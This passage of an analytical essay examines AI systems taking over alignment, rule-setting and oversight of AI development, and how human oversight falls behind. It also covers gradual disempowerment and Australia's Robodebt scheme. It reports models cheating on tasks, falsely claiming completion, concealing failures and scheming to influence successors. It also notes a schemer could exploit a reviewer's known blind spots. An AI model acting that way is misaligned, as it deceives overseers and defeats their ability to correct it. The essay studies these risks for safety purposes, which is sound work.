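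Three to five benchmarks (standard tests) measured each failure. As in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors, a method's score on each benchmark was the share of a gap it closed, here between the uncorrected model's score and a perfect one. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which makes it hard to get a high overall score while neglecting any one benchmark. If a method closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average would be 27%, but the geometric mean would be zero. The scoring program also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

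Scores rose on all ten failures. For each, the top method also beat the uncorrected model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also nearly always helped in Petri, an automated audit that uses simulated conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Methods that agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise, so using several was essential. AI monitors flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts for cheating, and none of those became a reported result.

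Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. People proposed ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was unfair, as the paper acknowledges, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Thirty runs in which the agents started from a human idea performed about as well as thirty in which they chose their own direction.

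The experiment closest to a closed development loop used a weaker model to correct a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. With about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model's score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The comparison probably overstates Sonnet 5's success, because it was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. Still, the result suggests that a model can help correct its successor, at least for failures that people have already described and can measure.

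People did that describing and measuring. They chose the ten failures, picked and validated the benchmarks, and set the rules about data and lost capability. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the corrections would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether they harmed abilities that nobody tested. In a full handover, AI would notice a new kind of failure, write the test for it, train the fix and decide that the model was ready to use again. Chen and colleagues propose research on the first two steps, including a tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into an evaluation.

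Stopping a system is also part of correcting it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, tells Claude not to undermine the ability of the people legitimately in charge to adjust, retrain or shut down AI systems. Claude may object, but it may not resist through lies or sabotage.

### Setting the rules

The use of AI to apply written rules to AI predates all the examples above. Researchers at Anthropic proposed Constitutional AI in 2022, according to the Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI*. People write a list of principles, and during training the model uses them to criticise and revise its own answers, which reduces the need for people to rate the answers. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, says the automated feedback in this early approach rewarded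 answers that fit the principles and penalised those that didn't. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan called the 2023 version an "AI system [that] supervises itself", as Çıtak reported in *Anthropic overhauls Claude’s Constitution with new safety ethics principles* (2026). By the definitions used here, this was self-checking and self-correction under rules that people had written.

AI also helped write the constitution of January 2026. The title page lists "several Claude models" among the authors. According to the acknowledgements, the models gave feedback on drafts and often supplied first-draft text, while Amanda Askell wrote most of the document and led its revision. Askell and colleagues want to develop more formal ways of asking Claude for its views, and they expect that later versions may include contributions from the model being trained. Anthropic makes the final decisions on safety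 through its official processes.

Claude also influences how future versions interpret the rules. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material for those versions, including example conversations, suitable answers and rankings of possible answers. The constitution deliberately relies more on judgement than on strict rules, so many passages can be read in more than one way. A model that writes thousands of examples of what such a passage means is interpreting it, and its successor learns from that interpretation as well as from the text. People can inspect the examples, but they are unlikely to read them all.

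Consulting Claude about its constitution is also circular. Anthropic trains Claude on one version, asks Claude what it thinks of the next, and trains later models on the result. Claude's approval may partly reflect its training. A model may be poorly placed to notice a flaw in principles that formed its own judgement, for the same reason that a reviewer similar to the model it checks misses faults. Its disagreement would still be informative.

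*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* proposes that Anthropic always ask the latest version of Claude Opus about changes to the constitution, and say publicly if it overrides the model's objection. This would give the model a right to be consulted but no veto. In a full handover, AI systems would propose amendments, choose between them and put them into effect through training. Anthropic intends to give Claude more autonomy as trust in it grows, but the constitution does not give Claude the power to amend it.

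### Two routes to self-governing AI

These tasks could pass to AI without any bad intent, simply because delegating them is convenient. Users grow tired of approving commands, so a classifier takes over. Engineers can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it, so the company relies more on the AI reviewer. Each decision can be reasonable, and some make the system safer. But the people making them are usually trying to remove a particular delay, and it may be nobody's job to ask how much governing people still do after all these decisions combined.

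Bowkis and colleagues describe where this could lead in safety research. In the early stage, AI runs experiments while people set the targets and put together the overall assessment of whether the next model is safe. Later, AI also invents the research methods and measures of success, and increasingly writes the assessment. People would then act like a funding body, deciding who gets resources and reading the reports. They would still have formal authority, but would exercise it using evidence that AI had selected and interpreted.

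The assessment can be badly wrong even if no agent deceives anyone. Training on human approval tends to remove the mistakes people notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. AI may also make errors that reviewers would never think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. These problems get worse as the volume of research grows, because human reviewers have limited capacity.

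The other route begins with a misaligned system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which a company unknowingly uses a scheming AI system in its own research and development. A scheming system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. It could influence the research that shapes its successors, including research meant to detect systems like it. If the successors shared its goals and received more responsibility, people's control would weaken with each generation.

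Faster progress makes this harder to catch. Stix and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which algorithms normally become 3 times more efficient in a year, and automated research raises this to 9 times. Efficiency would then triple twice a year, so a normal year's progress would take six months. The company would have half as long to examine each system before it had reason to replace it. If the company used the systems only internally, outsiders might not know that the pace had changed.

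A reviewer's chance of catching a fault differs between the two routes. Some careless errors fall where the reviewer can see them, so in the earlier example it still caught 8 of the 20 faults. A capable schemer that knew the reviewer's blind spots could put all 20 there, and the reviewer would catch none. A good record of catching ordinary mistakes would then give a company very little evidence that the reviewer could catch deliberate ones.

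There is much more evidence for delegation out of convenience, because Anthropic and OpenAI describe it in their own products. The Apollo Research scenario is hypothetical, although its report cites controlled experiments in which models schemed incompetently. Bowkis and colleagues add that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or take obviously deceptive actions. But the routes can also combine, because a company that has delegated most of its checking for convenience has fewer independent ways to discover that one of its models is misaligned.

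### Could small errors compound?

Anthropic describes two possible outcomes, neither of which is a forecast based on measurements. The rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. In the more hopeful case, well-aligned models find solutions that people have missed, or are wise enough to halt development if they find none.

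A good average rate of correction isn't enough if the same kinds of error escape every time, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and that each new generation inherits the tendency and increases the rate by half. Without checks, the rate after ten generations is about 58 in 1,000. If checks remove half of the misbehaviour in each generation, the rate falls by a quarter each time and ends below 1 in 10,000. But if the checks work this well on only half of the original misbehaviour and never detect the rest, the undetected part keeps growing. The total rate after ten generations is then about 29 in 1,000, even though the part that the checks can detect has almost disappeared.

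Errors can also build up in the evidence that a model is safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise, people first confirm that one agent isn't scheming. That agent helps to show that the next one isn't, and the next one then helps to assess its successor. Each assessment therefore has to establish that the new agent is safe and that people will be able to judge its research well enough to trust the following assessment. If one assessment is wrong, all the later ones rest on the work of an agent that should not have been trusted. Ordinary science often recovers from such mistakes because later experiments expose them. With a sufficiently dangerous model, people might discover the mistake only after the company had started using the model.

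The evidence covers only parts of this process. Models do make errors that could be passed on. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and report that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. Corrections can also have side effects. Chen and colleagues point to research in which consistency training, a technique that can reduce sycophancy, reinforced misaligned tendencies that a model already had. They therefore had Sonnet 5 work on all ten failures at once and rejected any fix that made another failure significantly worse.

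Sonnet 5's success is evidence that errors need not compound, since a weaker model left its successor better behaved on all the measures combined. But this was one step between two models, under rules people had set, and it covered ten known failures. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when failures are harder to observe. Their agents could test a fix in half an hour of training. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and measuring those reliably would take many long runs. Capabilities are easier to measure, so they could keep improving quickly while the corrections fell behind.

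## Why might human oversight fall behind?

A company can formally assign every governing task to people and still lose track of its AI systems, because the systems produce more work than its staff can follow. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could happen and how automation could also make supervision easier.

They define oversight of AI research and development as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing AI-written code for errors. By this definition, someone who understands a training run but can't stop it lacks oversight, and so does Wiener's overseer, who has an off switch but no information.

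The oversight gap is the oversight a process needs, which Chan and colleagues call oversight demand, minus the oversight it gets. A company can have plenty of capacity for oversight, meaning expertise, working hours and monitoring tools, and still have a wide gap if it leaves some of that capacity unused to save money. How much oversight a process needs depends on how someone weighs safety against speed and cost, so Chan and colleagues consider only what would raise or lower demand.

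| | Automation narrows the gap if | Automation widens the gap if |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | AI systems make fewer mistakes than people | AI systems make more mistakes than people; they produce more code, experiments and decisions to review; faster progress raises the stakes of each decision |
| Capacity and achievement | Researchers spend the time they save on oversight; agents leave detailed records; companies monitor agents continuously; AI tools check work better or more cheaply than people | People find AI's results or errors harder to understand; companies employ fewer researchers; staff lose hands-on knowledge or stop watching the agents; the pace leaves less time to think; a handful of people make the major decisions |

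Mistakes appear in both columns because a capable system might go wrong less often than a person but in new ways. It might learn from data an attacker has tampered with, or find a way to score well without doing the task. The last entry is about society more than any one company. If a few people with AI could replace a whole research staff, fewer colleagues could object to a dangerous project.

### More changes than people can check

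Suppose a team of reviewers can check 120 changes to a company's code each day. If the company produces 200 changes a day, the team can check 60% of them. If output doubles to 400, the team can check only 30%. Assuming every change needs a check, the shortfall grows from 80 changes a day to 280, which is three and a half times as large.

The company could hold changes until reviewers have checked them, but the queue would grow by 280 a day. After a five-day week it would reach 1,400 changes, nearly 12 days' work for the reviewers, so the company would soon have to produce less. The company could instead tell reviewers to check less carefully. If they now spend 16 minutes on each change, covering all 400 each day would leave them less than five minutes for each.

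Another choice is to check a sample. If 2% of changes are faulty, there are 8 faults a day, and a random sample of 120 changes will include 2.4 of them on average. A well-chosen sample will include more. If half the faults are in 100 changes to sensitive code, reviewers who check all of those and 20 of the others will see about 4.3 faults on average. The company could also let AI check whatever people can't, though an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code. The drawback of slowing down is obvious and immediate, while the other choices may seem to have no drawback until a serious fault gets through.

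Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company reports similar friction outside engineering. Its staff now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than it can pursue. Anthropic compares the problem to Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit how fast the whole can go.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence of how a company responds. It uses the records of 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of changes each engineer merged.

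Compared with early 2025, the company had 3.1 times as many changes but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

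People were still doing more reviewing in total. If these percentages have the same starting point as the growth in volume, the number of changes that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but this is also the pattern to expect if they have run out of time.

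The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. Human oversight per change clearly fell. The gap between the checking each change needed and the checking it received might not have widened if changes also needed less checking, or if the AI reviewers did the job well. The company was unusually favourable to AI and set no limits on spending for the tools, so output may grow less elsewhere.

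### Interventions that come too late

Wiener's worry about criticism that arrives too late also applies to AI companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made by AI in time to prevent serious harm.

Carlucci and colleagues used public documents to model a generic AI company with an internal coding agent, then applied three methods from safety engineering. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to look for gaps in the plan for who controls what, and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for situations in which giving, withholding or delaying an instruction would be unsafe. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variations in people's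 work can combine to cause harm even when nothing has failed.

One of the hazards they found with STPA is a safety team that shuts down an agent after it has already produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger correctly but had to wait for an internal procedure, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. An intervention works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm

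The documents describe a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. If an analyst then needs 20 minutes to understand the alert and a manager needs 10 to authorise a shutdown, the agent will have taken 360 actions. Making the agent twice as fast would double that number if staff response times stayed the same. The delay matters much less if the company can undo the agent's actions, as it can by restoring yesterday's code, than if the agent has sent confidential data to a stranger.

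Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that takes place after an agent's session ends, so a warning might reach the reviewer after the code is already in use. Carlucci and colleagues also found that public documents name someone who can expand an AI system's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. A company may have given someone that authority internally. If it hasn't, the agent would keep running while staff worked out who could act.

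Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, suggests measuring oversight by how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it could be. Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* reports his proposal and describes an incident in which OpenAI agents breached part of the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI quarantined the model and delayed related training only after the breach.

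Safeguards can also fall behind gradually. Staff grant exceptions to permissions and remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, while review requirements stay the same as the volume of work grows. Pressure to work faster drives all these changes, so the controls weaken together. A new model can also make monitoring inadequate suddenly if the company designed its monitors around the old one. Carlucci and colleagues reasoned from descriptions of how work is supposed to happen, so they identify ways controls can fail but not how often they do.

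### Automation bias and loss of skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more an automated system can do, the less its operators practise their skills and the less they know about what is happening. They are then least prepared to intervene when they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this argument to people who supervise AI agents.

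One danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Unlike the fatigue that comes from approving dozens of requests, it can affect a rested person making a single decision. A related problem is anchoring, in which seeing an AI's answer first makes people more likely to agree with it. Carlucci and colleagues point out that code reviewers often read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code. After reading that a change limits how often a failed payment is retried, a reviewer might check the limit carefully but miss, even with more time, that the change also deletes the error log.

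There is evidence that people can resist these biases. An experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* relies on, found that systems can reduce overreliance by making people think for themselves before accepting an AI's recommendation. However, people may like such systems less. In a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

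People may also gradually lose the ability to judge the work. In 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris described an "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which operators who become passive lose awareness of what a system is doing and struggle to take over. More recently, an observational study of colonoscopies suggested that doctors may have lost skill after exposure to AI. In a study of essay writing, people who used a language model had weaker brain connectivity and remembered less of what they had written.

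These results make skill loss plausible, but none of them directly measures how people supervise coding agents over several years. In a more closely related study, experienced developers who oversaw such agents took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts are often reasonable ways to save time, but they become dangerous when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

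There is good reason not to assume that people will adapt to AI agents in time, although some expect them to, as they did to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, whereas an agent carries out a long plan while the person has to keep track of it. The agent's capabilities may also change before people have learned how to supervise it. This argument leaves open whether better training or interfaces could help.

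Poor supervision might also affect the next model. If a company trains models on users' approvals, and tired users approve confident summaries without reading further, training could reward summaries that discourage close reading. The loop would still include an evaluation, but it would measure how easily people approve things. No study cited for this argument demonstrates the full cycle.

### Losing track of the work

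An engineer can keep all her skills and still not understand a system because she didn't build it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI's work could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything experts can't understand.

Some people inside AI companies already describe human oversight falling behind. One Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code. Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, said that staff now have to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first has produced. These are individual impressions, but they come from people with direct experience of the work.

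Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise, give firmer evidence. Developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with AI and some without. Using AI impaired their conceptual understanding and ability to read and debug code, without saving significant time on average. The experiments concerned learning, so they may provide little evidence about experts reviewing familiar code. But an agent's work is often unfamiliar to its supervisor, who may need to learn how it works before judging it.

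The standard for judging new code can change too. An agent reads the existing code before writing more, so its earlier work influences its later work. Over time it may also write many of the tests and much of the documentation. Carlucci and colleagues warn that if the agent consistently misunderstands something, that misunderstanding can become part of the tests that should catch it. A new employee might then mistake the agent's error for normal company practice.

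Even without AI, nobody understands every line of a large codebase, so complete understanding is too high a standard for oversight. Chan and colleagues compare AI to high-level programming languages, which let people write complex software without using the machine's own instructions. Few programmers can read the output of a compiler, the program that translates their code into those instructions, but programmers keep control because compilers rarely make mistakes. Losing detailed knowledge of AI's work would matter less if agents became as dependable as compilers. For now, agents sometimes cheat at tasks or falsely claim to have finished them, so somebody still needs to be able to check their work in detail.

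### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's February 2026 study of how people supervised Claude Code complicates the idea that people become passive as they grow used to agents. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, new users let the agent proceed without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after 750 sessions.

But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study as reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that users with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of the agent's work), and more experienced users around 9%. Anthropic attributes the combination to a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they have less reason to interrupt. Experienced users have moved from being in the loop to being on the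 loop, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The rate per turn may also exaggerate how closely they supervise if their turns are longer. For example, if a new user's turns contained 10 actions each and an experienced user's contained 40, the new user would interrupt once every 200 actions and the experienced user once every 444. These action counts are invented, but very long turns did get longer, with the 99.9th percentile of duration rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months.

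The averages could also combine different kinds of users, since those who approve everything automatically may not be the ones who interrupt. Even so, the rise in interruptions makes it unlikely that experienced users as a group have simply stopped watching. The rise would be more reassuring if there were evidence that they interrupt at the right moments.

### How AI could improve oversight

An AI agent can leave a record of every command it ran, along with its written reasoning and even the activity inside the model, while a human engineer who spends a day fixing a bug may leave only the finished code and a few messages. Chan and colleagues argue that such records could make AI's work easier to audit than equivalent human work. Investigators wouldn't have to depend on anyone's memory and could search thousands of sessions for the same mistake.

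Companies can also watch agents continuously, which would be impractical with human staff and socially unacceptable in most workplaces. AI tools may detect problems that people miss, as Claude's reviewer did in Anthropic's retrospective test. An agent that actually makes fewer mistakes than a person needs less supervision for the same task.

The time that automation saves could be the largest benefit. Suppose the team that checks 120 changes a day spends one hour of an eight-hour day on review and seven writing code. If agents take over the coding and the team spends half of the saved time on review, it will have four and a half hours for review. It could then check 540 changes a day just as carefully, which is more than the 400 in the earlier example.

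Chan and colleagues acknowledge that companies might use the saved time to develop more capable AI, which could increase the demand for oversight. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer commented on no more changes than before. The company's target was based on the number of merged changes, so developers had little reason to spend extra time checking one another's work. A company that set targets for the quality and coverage of review might get a different result.

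Records also have limits. They can be too long for anyone to read, and an agent's stated reasoning doesn't always match what caused its actions. Some agents conceal failures in their reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* accepts that better tools and explanations are necessary but argues they aren't enough, partly because people seldom examine explanations closely. Detailed records are most useful once somebody suspects a problem. Before then, people would probably have to rely on AI to tell them which parts to read.

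Most of these benefits increase the capacity for oversight. The workplace evidence is mainly about how much oversight people actually achieve, and more capacity increases that only if a company uses it. The reply is therefore a strong argument that automation could improve oversight, but a weaker argument that it will do so without deliberate effort.

### Evidence that would show which effect is stronger

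Several measurements that companies already collect can't show on their own whether human oversight is weakening. Anthropic reports, for example, that its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. This could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes or because staff catch fewer of them. To tell which, the company would need to know how many mistakes Claude made, including those nobody caught.

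One way to test whether reviewers are keeping up is to plant known faults in agents' work, as in the auditors' test for pro forma approvals. Airport security uses a similar method, projecting images of threats into X-ray scans to assess baggage screeners. If reviewers kept catching the same share of realistic faults as their workload grew, that would be good evidence that they were keeping up. A falling share, especially alongside shorter review times, would suggest that they were falling behind. Asking engineers to diagnose some faults without AI would help show whether they were losing skill or only lacked time.

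Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the company could also choose approved changes at random and have experts examine them thoroughly. Suppose the experts find 4 serious faults in a sample of 200, or 2%. A year later the company makes four times as many changes, and the experts again find 4 in 200. The fault rate is the same, but about four times as many faulty changes are going into use. With only four faults in each sample, both estimates would be rough. Similarly, in He and colleagues' data, the share of changes that were reversals didn't rise, but each developer made about 1.4 times as many reversals. For minor bugs the rate may be the better measure, but if a single fault could cause a disaster, the total matters more.

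Delay needs its own measures, such as the time between an alert and an intervention and the number of actions an agent takes in that time. Carlucci and colleagues would also track how much activity the monitors cover, how much work agents produce relative to what reviewers can handle, and how many exceptions to the rules have accumulated. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics covering automation, AI progress and oversight.

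Repeated measurements would be much more informative than a single audit, because a safeguard can work well at first and weaken later. AI companies hold most of the necessary data. He and colleagues could follow the change over 28 months because a company gave them access to its records, but that company sells customer-support software and doesn't have to supervise frontier AI development.

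## How could governments and companies lose control of decisions they automate?

Most institutions that use AI to make decisions buy it from someone else. A tax office or an insurer can still develop an oversight gap in the same way as an AI company, by letting its systems make more decisions than its staff can follow. These institutions also answer to people outside them, who can complain, sue, vote or take their business elsewhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that automation would weaken this outside pressure too, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

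### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well at present, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. People also influence them without trying, because none of the systems can run without human work and thought. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and the share paid to workers has stayed near 60% for over a century. Companies need people's work, which gives most people money to spend, and that spending leads companies to make what people want.

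Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive. A government that needs educated workers and a motivated army has a reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse orders.

The central premise is that AI weakens this need. Suppose a government raises 80% of its revenue from people's wages and spending and 20% from company profits. A strike that halves what people earn and spend costs it 40% of its revenue. If AI then takes over most of the work and the two shares swap, the same strike costs it only 10%, so people would have a quarter of the leverage they had before, even if they were richer.

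The closest parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Such governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. The parallel supports the premise but doesn't prove it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive a new source of income. But Norway still taxes its people's work, and a government would have much less human work to tax in an economy run by AI.

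Kulveit and colleagues add that AI could make existing bad incentives more powerful. For example, a lender may earn more when customers misunderstand its fees. Today it needs staff to write confusing letters, and some staff may object. An AI system could test thousands of versions and keep the one that misleads the most people.

One part of society might not rescue another, because a loss of control in one can reinforce a loss of control in the other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. Some remedies also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, at a time when the government needs them less.

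Governments and companies could lose control without anybody wanting them to. A company that keeps close human oversight may lose customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues give the same reason in answer to the objection that people would notice and stop the process. Many people might notice, but any company or country that held back alone would be at a disadvantage.

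In the last step, people lose influence in the economy, culture and the state together, until they can no longer command resources or affect what happens. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and think it could end in extinction. This step requires far more than the earlier ones, because AI would have to replace people in nearly every role that gives them leverage, and every attempt to reverse this would have to fail. Even if the earlier steps happen, the result could be only that governments and companies listen to people less.

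### Relative and absolute disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In one, relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or even become richer, but their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while people's income doubles from 60 units to 120. They can buy twice as much, but their share of the economy has fallen from 60% to 12%, and the other 88% responds to something other than their spending.

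Ordinary statistics might not reveal the loss of control. Crime could fall, public services could improve, and elections could go on as before. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would rely on AI to recommend and draft them, and even to explain existing law. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which remain marginal in the countries around them even though their artists have better tools and larger audiences than before.

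In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms. If their income doubled but competition from AI-run businesses tripled the price of land and energy, they could afford a third less of both, even though the economy looked rich. The state might treat people as a security risk and govern them through laws that nobody could understand without an AI system.

It's easier to see how relative disempowerment could begin than absolute disempowerment, because institutions can hand over decisions one at a time while everyone involved benefits. Absolute disempowerment also requires that people be unable to protect themselves with their remaining wealth and votes.

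### A benefits agency in four stages

An imaginary agency uses an AI system to decide 100,000 benefit cases a month. The system has one fault. When an employer pays several months of overdue wages at once, the system treats the sum as regular income and stops the worker's benefit. This happens in 1,000 cases a month.

At first the AI only drafts decisions, and a caseworker signs each one. She can find an error by checking the claimant's payslips and correct it before the claimant loses any money. She also sees enough cases to notice when the same mistake recurs. The main danger at this stage is automation bias, which could lead her to sign a plausible draft without checking the payslips.

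In the second stage the AI decides routine cases by itself, while caseworkers handle complicated claims and appeals. The system classifies the 1,000 faulty cases as routine, so nobody at the agency looks at them. The claimants are now the first to find the error, when their money stops. If one in ten appeals, caseworkers see 100 of the 1,000 cases and can reverse those decisions. A caseworker might notice that all 100 errors have the same cause, but the other 900 people get their money back only if she can persuade someone to search for their cases.

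Next, the agency lets AI hear first appeals. If it uses a similar model, that model may misread the payslips in the same way, just as an AI code reviewer may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose it wrongly rejects 90 of the 100 appeals, and one in ten of those claimants goes on to a tribunal. Only nine of the 1,000 people then reach a human judge. The tribunal can reverse those nine decisions, and a higher court could issue a ruling covering everyone else. But an automated appeals system that recognised the fault could find and correct all 1,000 cases on the same day, which no team of caseworkers could do.

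In the fourth stage, AI writes the minister's monthly report on how the system is performing. If we ignore appeals about anything else, the report would show 100,000 decisions, 100 appeals and 10 reversals, so 99.99% of decisions stood after first appeals. Those figures are accurate, but the system got 1,000 cases wrong, a hundred times as many as were reversed. Like Wiener's overseer, who has an off switch but no information, the minister can still order a correction or switch the system off but has no reason to.

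By then, the people most likely to find the error work outside the agency. They might be tribunal judges, auditors, journalists or charity advisers who meet several claimants with the same story. Auditors would need the original payslips, because the agency's summaries repeat the system's mistake. They could publish what they found, but only the minister, the courts or new legislation could make the agency act.

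People are still legally in charge of this agency and set its rules, but AI now decides most disputes about how the rules apply and checks its own compliance with them.

### What happened in Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia automated decisions about welfare debts in a way that resembles the second stage. The scheme, known as Robodebt, compared two sets of records and did simple division according to fixed rules, so it was not frontier AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, documented how the government had designed it and why it lasted so long.

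For years, the Department of Human Services had compared the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch could prompt an officer to read the file, contact the person and, if necessary, ask the employer for exact payment details, since it didn't prove that anyone owed money. The inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), states that officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. The new scheme was supposed to cover 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, more than 14 times as many per year.

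Officers could not have reviewed that many, and the government did not intend them to. It expected to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from this scheme, and the savings depended on involving the department's staff as little as possible. The system sent people a letter asking them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system spread their reported income evenly over the period of employment and calculated a debt from the average.

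The law, however, based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she correctly claimed benefit. Her employer reported $13,000 for the whole year, which averages $500 a fortnight. If her benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar above $150, the system would conclude that she had received $175 too much in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. It would bill her for $2,275, possibly with a 10% penalty, although she owed nothing. (The thresholds here are invented, but the method is the one the scheme used.)

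She then had to prove the system wrong. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, but the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that it would bill most people based on averages.

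As early as late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015, two ministers received a document saying that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal that went to Cabinet soon afterwards said no legislation was necessary and didn't mention averaging.

According to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued until November 2019 before announcing that it would no longer raise debts based on averages alone. That was about five years after the first legal warning. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging.

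Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at $1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over $750 million from 381,000 people, an average of about $2,000 each, and that the settlement was worth $1.2 billion.

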